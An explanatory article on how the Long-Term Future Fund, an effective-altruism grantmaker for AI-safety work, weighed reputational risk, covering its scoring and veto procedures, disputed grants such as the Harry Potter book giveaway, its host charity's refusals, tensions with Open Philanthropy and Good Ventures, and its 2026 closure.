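# How the Long-Term Future Fund weighed reputational risk to effective altruism in its grants

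## How the Fund made decisions and what its rules said about risk

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a grantmaking fund within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It pooled donations and made mostly small grants to people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, above all those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It started in 2017, and its managers announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Many grantees were individuals or new projects with no institution behind them, and some of their plans looked odd to outsiders. The Fund's grants therefore carried reputational risk, the chance that a grant would make people think worse of EA, the charity that paid it, a donor or the field of AI safety. Some critics held that worry about this risk kept money from unconventional but valuable work, while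 others complained that the Fund worried too little.

EA Funds, the programme that ran the LTFF, had three other funds, for global health and development, animal welfare and EA's own infrastructure. *Effective Altruism Funds*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, explains why donors might give through a fund. Managers who know a cause well choose the recipients, and donors may get a tax deduction even when the money goes to a small or speculative project that could not offer one itself. The arrangement requires a charity to act as intermediary, and the grants carry that charity's name.

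The Fund's managers, a small and mostly part-time team, only recommended grants. The host organisation made the grants and could refuse a recommendation. In 2019 the host was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports and promotes the movement. EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020, though both stayed inside a parent organisation, the Effective Ventures Foundation. By the time of the closure CEA was the host again.

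The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), an official payout report, lists 21 grants worth $875,150. In 2022 the Fund made about 250 grants worth about $10 million, according to the fund manager Linch Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. EA Funds counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over the Fund's whole life. The average grant was roughly $40,000 in all three cases, so the Fund grew almost entirely by making more grants rather than bigger ones.

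Applications also grew, from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal (2023), then the Fund's chair. One manager, answering questions under Zhang's post, estimated that around 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff handled some 250 grants a year. That allows less than four hours per application, which is not much time to judge whether a plan will work, let alone what publicity it might attract.

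### Scores, budget shares and vetoes

Oliver Habryka, then one of the Fund's five managers, gave the most detailed account of how they reached decisions. He described the April 2019 round, which drew about 100 applications, in comments on the forum post announcing the Fund's recommendations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

The team listed every application in a spreadsheet with a column for each manager and for two advisers. Each person could score an application from −5 to +5, mostly working alone and abstaining if they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held video calls about every application that had at least one supporter. They agreed on follow-ups, such as speaking to the applicant or a referee, and discussed deeper disagreements one to one, changing their scores as they went. By the end, almost every grant they made had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined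 score above 3. Habryka reported this as a pattern in the results, so it may not have been a formal cut-off.

Some managers disliked the outcome. Habryka thought the method rewarded projects that everybody found vaguely acceptable but nobody was excited about. Late in the review period, the team tried letting each manager propose grants for 15% of the total budget and, separately, for 45% of it. Managers had most of the say over grants in their own 15% share, though another manager could veto them. The team then added up the proposals from the 45% shares until the money ran out.

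If the budget was the $923,150 that the managers recommended that spring, a 15% share came to about $138,000, or three or four typical grants. Five such shares make up three quarters of the budget, so in principle most of the money could go to grants that only one manager supported, unless another manager objected.

An example with invented scores shows how much one worried manager could affect a decision. Suppose four managers give a project +4, +3, +1 and 0, and the fifth, who expects an ugly news story about EA, gives it −5. The total falls from 8 to 3. Because it is no longer above 3, the project probably fails. If the other four had given +5, +5, +4 and +3, the total would be 12 even with the −5, and the grant would go through. Under the revised method, the worried manager can veto a grant in somebody's 15% share however strongly the other four support it. Habryka mentioned the veto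 only in connection with the 15% shares, and did not explain whether supporters could bring a vetoed grant back through the 45% shares.

The change of method made little difference that round. It added one grant and removed another, and Habryka gave no example of anyone using the veto. Managers had the power to block a grant, but the procedure doesn't show how often they used it or why. The scores would not have revealed their reasons either, because each score was a single number, and a manager who thought a plan was bad could have entered the same −4 as one who thought it would embarrass EA.

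The managers' shortage of time probably gave a single manager's objection more weight. Commenting on a draft conflict-of-interest policy, Habryka explained that usually only one or two managers had enough background to assess a given project, and that the whole team could not realistically spend more than an hour together on each grant. Imagining a hostile headline about a piece of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) takes much less expertise than judging the research itself. So a manager who knew little about the research could still raise a reputational objection, and the one who knew most had little time to answer it. This is an inference from how the team worked, and nobody on the team described a case where it happened.

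The Fund later assigned each application to a lead investigator, with input from one to three colleagues, and compared the scores with a threshold. *Our grantmaking process* describes a similar system at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a separate but related fund that shared some of the LTFF's managers. Its scores also run from −5 to +5, but the *average* has to exceed a threshold, "likely" between 2.5 and 3. Averaging makes it much easier for one determined opponent to block a project. Four scores of +4 and one of −5 add up to 11, well above the LTFF's 2019 threshold, but they average 2.2, which would fail at the ARM Fund. These are the ARM Fund's figures, and the LTFF's own later threshold may have been different.

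### Reputation, law, scope and harm

Funders in EA use "downside risk" to mean any way a grant could do harm. One kind is reputational harm, which happens when someone hears about the grant and thinks worse of somebody connected with it. It often comes up alongside three other reasons for turning a project down.

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, distinguishes legal risk from reputational risk. Legal risk concerns what the host charity may lawfully pay for, and on what terms. Some grants were legally complex because they went to individuals, to for-profit companies or to work close to policy and advocacy; some "created reputational risks for CEA and EA". The two risks can overlap, but a grant can carry either one alone. A lawful grant might still look terrible to the public, and a stipend for an unknown researcher abroad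 might take a charity's lawyers a week to arrange without attracting any press attention.

A project outside the Fund's scope should get its money elsewhere, however good it is and however well the public would receive it, because donors gave to the Fund for a particular purpose.

A grant can do direct harm without damaging anyone's reputation. When Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects, the write-up included a worry that such work could draw attention away from better approaches and dilute the field with dubious assumptions. That would be bad even if nobody outside the field noticed. In 2023, Zhang was hesitant about funding organisations whose leaders seemed unusually likely to be "interpersonally dangerous". Direct harm and reputational risk overlap in this case, because a leader who mistreats people will probably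 also bring bad publicity. But the mistreatment is reason enough to refuse funding, so not every such refusal is an attempt to protect reputation.

It also matters whose reputation is at stake, since the people who choose a grant may not be the ones it harms. CEA had other programmes and its own standing as a charity to protect. A large donor might not want to be associated with a particular project. AI safety researchers had an interest in being taken seriously by academics and governments, and EA as a movement had an interest in not looking foolish or sinister to everyone else. A grant could hurt one of these without affecting the others. For instance, a sloppy paper that thanked the Fund in its acknowledgements might make machine learning researchers respect AI safety less, even if CEA's trustees never heard about it.

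### What the written policies covered

The Fund's donor page warned people about the kind of grant they would be paying for. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, a copy of that page on another funding platform, probably dates from late 2023 or soon after, since it mentions a temporary head serving while the Fund looks for a new chair. It gives seven reasons not to donate. One is a preference for established organisations, because recent grants had gone mostly to newer organisations and individual researchers and would probably continue to. Others include doubts about the risks from AI and about whether anyone can improve the long-term future. The list doesn't include the possibility that a grant might embarrass the donor or the movement. After 2024, the Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* listed backing for "weirder" projects, which other funders might find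 too risky, among the reasons for such a fund to exist.

The April 2019 announcement said CEA would carry out legal and practical due diligence on each recommended grant before paying it. CEA would check whether the grant was compatible with its charitable objectives and whether making it was logistically feasible. Habryka guessed at the time that one or two grants might fail on logistics. Of the 23 grants the managers had recommended, two were never paid through CEA. The ARM Fund describes its own due diligence in much the same way and singles out the finer points of charity law.

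The longest written policy is the draft in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*, which dates from the years when none of the managers worked on the Fund full-time. It covered personal ties, supplementing a general CEA policy on financial and professional ones. Managers would have to recuse themselves if they were a close relative of the applicant, or if they were in a romantic relationship with the applicant or had been within the past year. Managers who had an older relationship with the applicant (the draft suggests "more than three dates" as a guideline) or shared a house with them could still vote, but if they did and the grant went ahead, the Fund would have to disclose the connection publicly.

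Readers of the draft found it too lax, and several wanted managers to recuse themselves far more often. Habryka replied that the manager with the conflict was often the only one who understood the project, so frequent recusal would mean losing some of the best grants. Disclosure, he said, would at least let donors judge for themselves. One commenter added that the Fund depended on donors who knew only what it published, whereas a foundation advising a few wealthy people could give them the details privately.

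The draft protects the quality of decisions and the trust of donors. It does not mention bad publicity, and it makes some more likely, because a fund that discloses that a manager used to date a grantee gives its critics material. A funder more concerned with its image would keep the relationship quiet by having the manager stand aside. Habryka accepted the risk of criticism for the sake of openness, at least in the draft.

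By December 2020, when it held a public question session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) was referring donors to a page on how it chose grants. The current wording of EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach*, the general page for all the funds, dates from late 2025 or later, since it refers to the foundation Open Philanthropy by its new name, Coefficient Giving. The page's central idea is expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of $100,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000 both have an expected value of $1,000, so a grant that seems strange or unlikely to work can still be a good bet if the possible gain is large enough.

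"Risk" here means the chance that the money achieves nothing. The manager Adam Gleave used the word in much the same way in the 2020 session when he explained that the Fund would back projects likely to fail. Reputational risk is the chance of ending up worse off than if the Fund had done nothing, and a funder can accept the first kind of risk while worrying about the second. The page's closest reference to reputational risk is a short passage on indirect effects: the managers should probably not make a grant if its bad side effects outweigh its direct benefits.

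The announced due diligence tests, the conflict-of-interest draft, the warning to donors and the *Grantmaking approach* page do not mention reputation or publicity. They contain no instruction to avoid grants that might look bad or to disregard appearances. The managers did discuss reputation, sometimes at length, but each remark is evidence of that manager's own view, not of a Fund rule.

A manager who wanted to count reputational harm could treat it as an indirect effect, but would have to guess its size because there were no official figures. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of good and a 2% chance of causing a scandal. The expected benefit is 10 units. If the scandal would do 200 units of harm to EA, the expected harm is 4 units and the grant is still worth making. If it would do 600 units of harm, the expected harm is 12 units and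 the manager should reject the grant.

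## How managers weighed reputation in particular grants

The Fund had no rule about reputation, so each manager had to decide how much it mattered. The fullest public argument about this concerned a grant Oliver Habryka recommended in April 2019. It was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin, who was working with EA Russia, to give away copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 2,000-page work of fan fiction in which Harry studies magic scientifically. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a prominent writer on rationality and AI risk. About 650 students would receive the book as a prize at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. The grant came to about $43 for each set of four hardbacks, which Yagudin later called an upper bound, and he expected the Kyiv sets to cost $34 to $40.

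### The Harry Potter books

In the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post, Habryka based his case on the book's effect on its readers, whether olympiad students were the right audience, and whether the team could carry out the project.

His main evidence for the book was that a good number of the community's most valued people had come in through it, including some of that round's grantees and grantmakers. He thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well. Its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and drop the hypotheses when the predictions fail. Real findings, such as those about cognitive biases and genetics, constrain what can happen in the story, and a careful reader can work out the ending in advance.

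The students were young and very able, and most had not yet made big decisions such as where to study. Habryka worried about adults trying to change the course of minors' lives, but Yagudin was working through the competitions' organisers, who had long experience protecting students.

The team was the weakest part of the case for the grant. Habryka didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. But Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented students, and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the book. That was enough for Habryka, "especially given its relatively limited downside". He did not mention reputation in his write-up.

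Igor Terzic disagreed about the downside. He saw potentially significant "PR and reputational risk", particularly for a fund meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and suggested that the EA Meta Fund, the sister fund for building the movement, would suit the project better. That suggestion is an objection about scope, and moving the grant to another EA fund would have done little to protect EA's reputation. Habryka asked what kind of harm Terzic had in mind, since the organisers had apparently read the book and were keen to hand it out.

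Another commenter said that some people think the book is badly written and some find fan fiction off-putting. Students who reacted that way might think less of EA and of the rationality community, the overlapping movement around Yudkowsky's writing. The commenter called these concerns minor and thought the answer depended on how many students would react badly.

Habryka replied that the books would carry no significant EA branding. They would come with a pamphlet for SPARC and its European counterpart, and many olympiad students had already heard of the book. He thought that, at worst, some students would come to dislike the book or the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. He said he had a vague feeling that there could be stranger effects later, but he couldn't describe them concretely and asked to hear other concerns.

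The application was a little less reassuring about branding, because it proposed adding "an EA / rationality leaflet" made by CFAR. But Yagudin told another critic that his team had not approached the olympiad organisers as effective altruists, because he was mindful of the reputational risks. He had taken this precaution before any manager or commenter asked for it.

These precautions could only affect what the students thought. Anyone who read the Fund's recommendation would see that EA donors were paying for Harry Potter fan fiction. A commenter posting as kbog argued that posting about the giveaway could be bad publicity, even though the giveaway itself was not. Asked why, kbog claimed to have seen this happen before and concluded that the Fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. Readers voted that second comment down to −8. Because kbog gave no example, the claim is hard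 to test, but the distinction is a good one, since a harmless project can still make an embarrassing headline even if EA's name isn't on the books.

Making the grant privately would also have put the Fund's reputation at risk. Donors relied on the Fund's public reports, and a hidden grant that later came to light would probably have looked worse than an odd one that the Fund had explained. Habryka did not make this argument to kbog, but elsewhere in the discussion he gave openness with donors as one of his main reasons for writing at such length. He wrote that he would keep arguing for early-stage and "potentially weird looking grants" as long as he was a manager, and that donors should know this.

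Morgan Lawless made the longest criticism, which was mostly about evidence. Lawless argued that EA promised careful analysis, but Habryka had offered none to show that the grant was among the best ways to spend $28,000. Books that explained EA directly would be cheaper, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. Lawless added that students who had done well at a mathematics olympiad had little need for lessons in reasoning. Lawless therefore expected that a newcomer who read the recommendation would be "utterly disenchanted by the entire movement", because EA would seem no more rigorous than other charities.

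Terzic and Lawless both worried about EA's reputation, but protecting it from one risk could expose it to another. Keeping EA out of sight would make students less likely to associate it with a strange book, yet Lawless wanted material with more EA in it. Habryka thought it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade school students to join the movement, and that the organisers would see the other books as recruitment material. A story about a movement recruiting teenagers at a mathematics competition could well have been worse than one about fan fiction.

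Habryka's replies were strongest on the practical points. The organisers wanted this book and had shown no interest in the alternatives, and no other funding was available for it. Ben Pace, another commenter, defended the educational aim, arguing that doing well in competitions is different from thinking clearly about important questions. He said the grant looked like one of the safest bets in the round. But nobody had measured the book's effect on olympiad students, and counting the successful people who loved it leaves out everyone who read it and did nothing. Lawless had a point on the evidence. The prediction about newcomers was as speculative as Habryka's about students.

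According to the Long-Term Future Fund's official payout report, a private donor decided to pay for the books before CEA had decided whether to do so. CEA did not reject the books, on reputational or any other grounds, but a quick reader could think it had, because the report lists the grant under recommendations that CEA did not approve, next to one to Lauren Lee that CEA did refuse. What CEA would have decided is unknown. The private payment kept the Fund's name off the final transaction, but the argument between the manager who recommended the grant and its critics was already public.

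### The camp and the hotel

The same round included a grant whose possible harms were much more serious. Johannes Heidecke asked for $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, which brought aspiring researchers together for several weeks of work online and then nine days in person near Madrid. Nicole Ross, who worked on EA Grants, a separate CEA programme, had also considered funding it. They agreed the Fund should make the grant but wanted its announcement to include a summary of Ross's concerns.

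Ross feared that the camp might put off very good people, who might have a bad experience there or find the other participants much weaker and form a low opinion of AI safety or EA. Ross also pointed out that bad interactions at any residential event, such as sexual harassment, could lead to "harm and/or PR issues". Ross suggested giving the organisers more support and advice, which could reduce both the harm and the bad publicity.

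Habryka had similar worries. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that interpersonal conflict had badly affected many participants. He also thought the camp might become the main centre for alignment work in Europe, so a poor one could hold the field back there for years. He weighed these concerns against good reports from past participants, a shortage of opportunities in Europe and the camp's low cost. He judged the effects very likely to be positive, but wanted to talk to the organisers much more before recommending a renewal. A CEA staff member had raised the possibility of bad publicity, which led to a published warning, but CEA still paid the $25,000 grant.

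Habryka's feedback to the EA Hotel, which he posted with its founder's permission, shows how he thought about press coverage. The hotel, in Blackpool, England, gave people working on EA projects free or nearly free room and board for up to two years. Habryka liked it as a safety net for people with risky or unconventional ideas. He also thought it was more likely than most projects he had recommended to do more harm than good, though probably not enormous harm.

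One of his complaints was that the hotel had been too eager for newspaper coverage. He compared this to the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each act alone, the most enthusiastic one acts and everyone is affected, because whoever talks to journalists first sets the story for the whole movement. He feared that articles about free accommodation would attract people who wanted the accommodation and cared little about EA. He did not object to the hotel looking strange, and thought EA was "broadly far too risk-averse" about weirdness.

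The founder replied that the hotel had never sought coverage. *The Economist* picked up the story from a blog, and the founder learned of the article three days before it went to press. A reporter from *The Times* booked a phone call, then turned up at the door with a photographer at the scheduled time. After that, the hotel consulted people in EA, including some at CEA, and turned down about 20 requests. Habryka then wrote that his own point was mostly false, though he still felt that something had gone wrong in that area. Jonas Vollmer, one of the Fund's two advisers, thought the hotel had handled the press worse than most EA organisations would by then, but that this hardly mattered for current grants because press interest had died down.

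Habryka's remaining worries were about the residents. Young, dedicated people looking for guidance could be easy targets for somebody seeking influence over them, and an isolated group might drift into conflict with the rest of EA. Vollmer suggested vetting guests more carefully in case the hotel supported people doing accidental harm. Habryka hesitated because a high bar might frighten off the people who most needed a safety net, including those who had criticised powerful figures or institutions. His hesitation suggests that avoiding embarrassment was not his priority. He thought he would probably recommend a grant to the hotel in the next round and favoured covering its costs for a year.

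In all three cases a reputational worry became public and the manager still favoured the project. These cases are not a fair sample, because the Fund published its reasons for recommending grants but gave rejected applicants public feedback only if they agreed to it. When asked why he turned applications down, Habryka gave several common reasons, including that a plan might have bad consequences that the applicant had not properly considered and that Habryka had no time to explain. Some of those consequences may have been reputational, but he gave no examples.

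Grants that seemed unlikely to do much harm, by contrast, could get a lighter review. Habryka felt least sure of a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis for studying AI safety, but was comfortable checking it less thoroughly, partly for this reason. Reputation could also count in a project's favour. Habryka recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, and praised him for presenting it as a technical problem without making it political or setting "good" researchers against "bad" ones. He thought Miles would improve the reputation of AI safety among computer scientists.

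### What the write-ups did to the risk

Habryka's candor made reputational risk harder to control. He acknowledged that some of his grants had "more publicly defensible" arguments than the ones he gave, but he wanted to explain what had actually convinced him. The post drew more than 240 comments, many of them about details that a shorter report would have left out.

One anonymous commenter listed the oddest-sounding grants in a single paragraph, with the fan fiction first and Miles's "unsuccessful youtube videos" soon after. According to the write-up, however, Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views on his own channel, and his appearances on a larger channel often got more than 100,000. The comment was roughly the kind of publicity kbog had predicted, though it appeared on EA's own forum rather than in a newspaper.

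One reader found the mockery rude but useful, because supporters of a grant that looks absurd from the outside should be very sure of their reasons before going ahead. Habryka answered that weirdness was a poor guide to a project's impact, good or bad. He thought it was worth noticing but not enough reason to dismiss an idea, and that EA funders already gave it far too much weight. A commenter replied that the feeling that something is weird protects people from cults and other bad ideas, even when they can't say what is wrong. The commenter agreed that the best projects would often be weird, but said that many EA institutions were trying to win status and academic respect and therefore needed the movement as a whole not to look strange.

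Openness also won the Fund some respect. One reader disagreed with some of the decisions but thought "significantly more favorably" of the Fund after seeing the reasoning, and another found the post more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, the charity evaluator. A reader who read more than 180 of the comments listed four recommendations, worth $138,000 in total, to which several people still objected. The objections listed were about thin evidence, overlap between projects and whether a grant was the right way to pay for them. The list also included the book grant, as a risky use of money. Reputation was a fairly small part of the objections, even in the round that caused the most argument about it.

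The managers and grantees bore the downsides of this openness. Several commenters warned that hostile questions would make it harder to recruit managers and would lead managers to publish less. One added that grantees might refuse to let the Fund discuss them publicly if they expected readers to ridicule them. Habryka later said he was happy with the reception overall.

The worry about grantees proved reasonable, as the Fund reported feedback in late 2020 that its payout reports might be discouraging people from applying if they did not want a detailed public account of their grant. The Fund urged them to apply anyway, and said it showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it and tried to respect the grantee's wishes. The reputation at issue here was the applicant's own. An unconventional researcher might not apply for fear of looking foolish, even if no manager had weighed the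 grant's effect on EA.

### Later rounds

There is much less public evidence about reputation after the spring of 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund's next payout report, *August 2019* (2019), records $415,697 in grants and another set of recommendations that the Fund did not pay for. It says these applicants had found other money or moved on to a different project. As with the books, an unpaid recommendation is poor evidence that somebody objected to it.

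By 2023, people outside the Fund had some influence over what it published. In a comment under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), someone writing for the Fund said that parts of the appendix were a compromise with others at Effective Ventures, the parent organisation. The comment was about how much work experience applicants should have and did not mention reputation. Still, such compromises make the Fund's later reports a less direct guide to the managers' own opinions than Habryka's write-ups were.

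Managers spoke about publicity more directly in the question session that Linch Zhang opened in September 2023. One manager, who admitted having little data, guessed that "very PR-risky" grants were among those the managers disagreed about most. If the guess was right, the managers had no common view of how much reputation should count, as one would expect without a rule. It would also suggest that some managers supported such applications, since they would not have disagreed about applications they all wanted to reject. The guess does not show how the disagreements usually ended.

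Another manager reported spending less time checking for reputational harm when Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in EA, had already supported a project. This was sensible for a team with only a few hours per application, because Open Philanthropy had probably looked for problems itself, and one more grant from a smaller fund would add little to any scandal. The practice benefited applicants who already had a large backer. An independent researcher applying for a first grant had no such backer, so the manager would have had to do the whole check.

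## How the host organisation and large donors limited the Fund

The managers could not pay a grant themselves, even when they agreed that it was worth some embarrassment. Bergal mentioned in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that EA Funds was a fiscally sponsored project, meaning it operated under a charity's legal status instead of its own. If a regulator asked whether a stipend had served a charitable purpose, or a journalist asked why anyone had paid for it, the charity had to answer. The managers risked their own reputations, but most had other jobs and could leave. The charity had other programmes to protect and gained little from any single $40,000 grant, so it had reason to be more cautious than the managers even if it agreed with them about the value of the work.

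CEA hosted the Fund until the separation in 2020, after which CEA and EA Funds spent five years as projects within Effective Ventures. In April 2025, calebp, Robinson and Howie announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) that Effective Ventures was winding down and that the two projects would leave it as a single organisation under CEA's name. They aimed to finish by 1 July 2025. "Calebp" is the forum name of Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds at the time and later wrote the announcement that the LTFF was closing.

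### Refusals and referrals

The only outright refusal on record was of a grant to Lauren Lee. In spring 2019 the managers recommended $20,000 for Lee to help people in EA, and people working on existential risks, avoid burnout and get more done. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, CEA turned it down because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round. CEA declined that too, because it fell outside the Fund's "historical scope". A private donor who knew about the application then paid for the project.

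A revised application could fix the legal problem. The disagreement about scope was harder to settle, because the managers had recommended the project twice and presumably thought it belonged in the Fund, but CEA's view prevailed. It isn't clear what CEA considered in scope, since in the same spring round it paid $50,000 for a community hub for rationalists and effective altruists, with Vyacheslav Matyuhin as the grantee, and $30,000 for Eli Tyre's work on rationality and community building. CEA did not give reputation as a reason, and there is no evidence that it was one. Lee's grant was about 2% of the money the managers had recommended that spring.

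Two years later, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), another payout report for the LTFF, records 27 grants worth $1,650,795 and two more, worth $120,000 together, that the Fund referred to private funders. The introduction gives no reason for the referrals, but the report explains that if public reporting made it hard for the Fund to support a request, the managers could pass it to donors who didn't have to publish anything. They could also leave out a grantee's name, as they did for two grants in that round. The referred projects may have needed more privacy than leaving out a name would give, but a legal obstacle or a worry about publicity would explain the referrals equally well.

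Private money eased the host's limits for some applicants, such as Lee, but an applicant would have gone without funding if no willing donor had heard about the project.

### Separation from Open Philanthropy

Unlike the host, Open Philanthropy could not refuse individual LTFF grants, but the Fund relied on its money. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was supplying a substantial share of the LTFF's budget and paying all of EA Funds' operating costs. The two organisations also shared staff, as EA Funds acknowledged when it announced plans to separate them. Bergal had chaired the LTFF since February 2021 and worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021. Bergal's supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and met Parikh regularly to discuss EA Funds.

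Under the new plan, Bergal and the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund would step down, and Parikh would report to a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy. Parikh hoped EA Funds would then feel "less beholden" to its largest donor and free to support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. The change would also reduce the risk that either organisation's actions would harm the other. Parikh did not say whether this included reputational harm, though that would be an obvious example.

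Instead of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy offered the Fund $2 for every $1 it raised elsewhere over six months, up to $3.5 million, so two thirds of the matched money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Fund had to raise $1.75 million from other donors to claim the full amount. Linch and calebp reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) that it had raised about $1.1 million by mid-September 2023, which the match turned into $3.3 million. The Fund had claimed the whole match by late December.

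The offer was made on the assumption that the Fund would keep operating broadly as before. Managers could change course, but they could then lose the automatic match. That might have discouraged a sudden move towards stranger grants, though no such effect is documented. The match also made the Fund's reputation with ordinary donors more valuable, because losing a $1,000 donation now meant losing $3,000. One longtime EA donor responded to the announcement by calling the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund a "slush fund" that the big organisations used for their friends, but conceded that this impression might be out of date.

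### The dispute over Good Ventures

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It explained that expanding into so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It did not name the areas.

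In *An update from Good Ventures*, posted on the EA Forum, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy (2024) shared the foundation's decision not to take on some kinds of work. His one example was research into whether digital minds could matter morally. Commenters added the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Habryka said the change also ruled out grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation he runs, although it worked on AI safety. He called the policy a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" and thought it had little to do with having fewer priorities.

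Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about anything that might hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz answered that this was "basically right", but that he thought such grants also harmed "the movement/EA brand". He wrote that work on digital minds encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

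He later retracted the comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He had read the second half of Habryka's guess as going beyond reputation, and objected when people summarised his position as fear of bad publicity. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He had less energy, attention and political influence to spare than money, and each new area used some of them up. He also felt responsible for what his money did, whether or not it drew publicity. He did not want to wake up to find someone he loathed "getting platformed" and learn that he had paid for the platform.

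Moskovitz did not think giving through an intermediary would solve the problem. When a commenter suggested endowing an independent organisation to make the unusual grants, he replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him critics would still hold him responsible. In 2019 his side had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people there associated the two, and a public clarification helped only a little. If Moskovitz was right, a donor to the LTFF could also take some of the blame for its oddest grants, however independent the managers were.

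Habryka thought Moskovitz had misjudged what would damage EA. He argued that early support for strange questions had helped attract other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn, and that people respect those who follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. Moskovitz doubted that those donors would have stayed away without that support. Neither could show what would have happened. Moskovitz accepted that the work he dropped might have value, but said he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than remain responsible for it.

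In April 2025, Habryka said on the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Projects now had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, he said, because the staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A project that was quite safe could still be ruled out if it took an hour to explain why. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

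Moskovitz's comments from 2024 support part of this. He wrote that he couldn't know all the grantees and that he had first tried to make more precise cuts but then needed "broad strokes", which is close to Habryka's point about the lack of time for exceptions. After the podcast was posted on LessWrong, the rationalist discussion site that Lightcone runs, a reader commenting under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* collected Moskovitz's objections and argued that Habryka had oversimplified his motives. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the general picture while complaining about particular misreadings. Moskovitz's comments show that reputation was one of his reasons, but not that it was the main one.

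Habryka's claim was also about Open Philanthropy's grants, not the LTFF's. Neither he nor Moskovitz said that the LTFF had to apply the same test. The Fund was more likely affected indirectly, because a major donor had become more cautious and some projects that lost its support would have applied to the Fund instead. In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its position, becoming open to work on digital minds and, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some smaller areas. Berger did not consider this a huge change, since by then Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors.

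### Why the managers closed the Fund

Parikh published the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement on 11 August 2026, the day EA Funds launched a successor, according to the EA Forum's entry *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Speaking personally, Parikh gave several reasons unrelated to reputation. Few others were making grants in AI safety in 2017, but many were by 2026. Parikh thought the field now needed hours spent evaluating applications less than it needed people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them quickly, and doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to become such a person. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable.

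Another reason was what Parikh called "institutional friction". Most of the Fund's grants "sat comfortably within what CEA can do", but a meaningful share of the ones that excited Parikh most carried legal or reputational risk. Many of these took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to disproportionate risk. Over time, Parikh wrote, "I found myself shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities."

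This is the clearest evidence that the caution of the Fund's host, CEA, changed what the Fund did. It also means that counting refusals would understate the effect, perhaps greatly, because managers who expect trouble from CEA may never recommend the grant.

Parikh named no grants, gave no numbers and did not separate time lost to lawyers from worries about publicity, so it is unknown how much of the friction was reputational. The only examples in the announcement are of legal complexity. Some of the friction may date from the years under Effective Ventures, since CEA had returned as host only about a year earlier.

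Parikh did not blame CEA, and described its position as "a reasonable trade for CEA to make", though not one Parikh wanted to make personally. Parikh believed the other managers had similar preferences. Parikh was going to advise the successor fund and may have been speaking diplomatically, but the view is also easy to defend. It is reasonable for an organisation with many programmes to turn down a promising grant that puts the others at risk, and for a grantmaker to prefer to work somewhere else.

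### The remaining money and the new funds

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The managers kept control of three quarters of it, about $2.8 million, for existing applications and other longtermist projects. Most of this was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant.

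Habryka had wanted a less cautious system for some time. In an earlier conversation with Chen, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he described the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme whose software he had helped build, as risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it allowed. On the new platform, funders and evaluators each rank the projects they want to support. If two funders with budgets of $2 million and $1 million both want a project to receive $30,000, they pay $20,000 and $10,000 respectively. If only one wants to fund it, that funder pays the whole amount.

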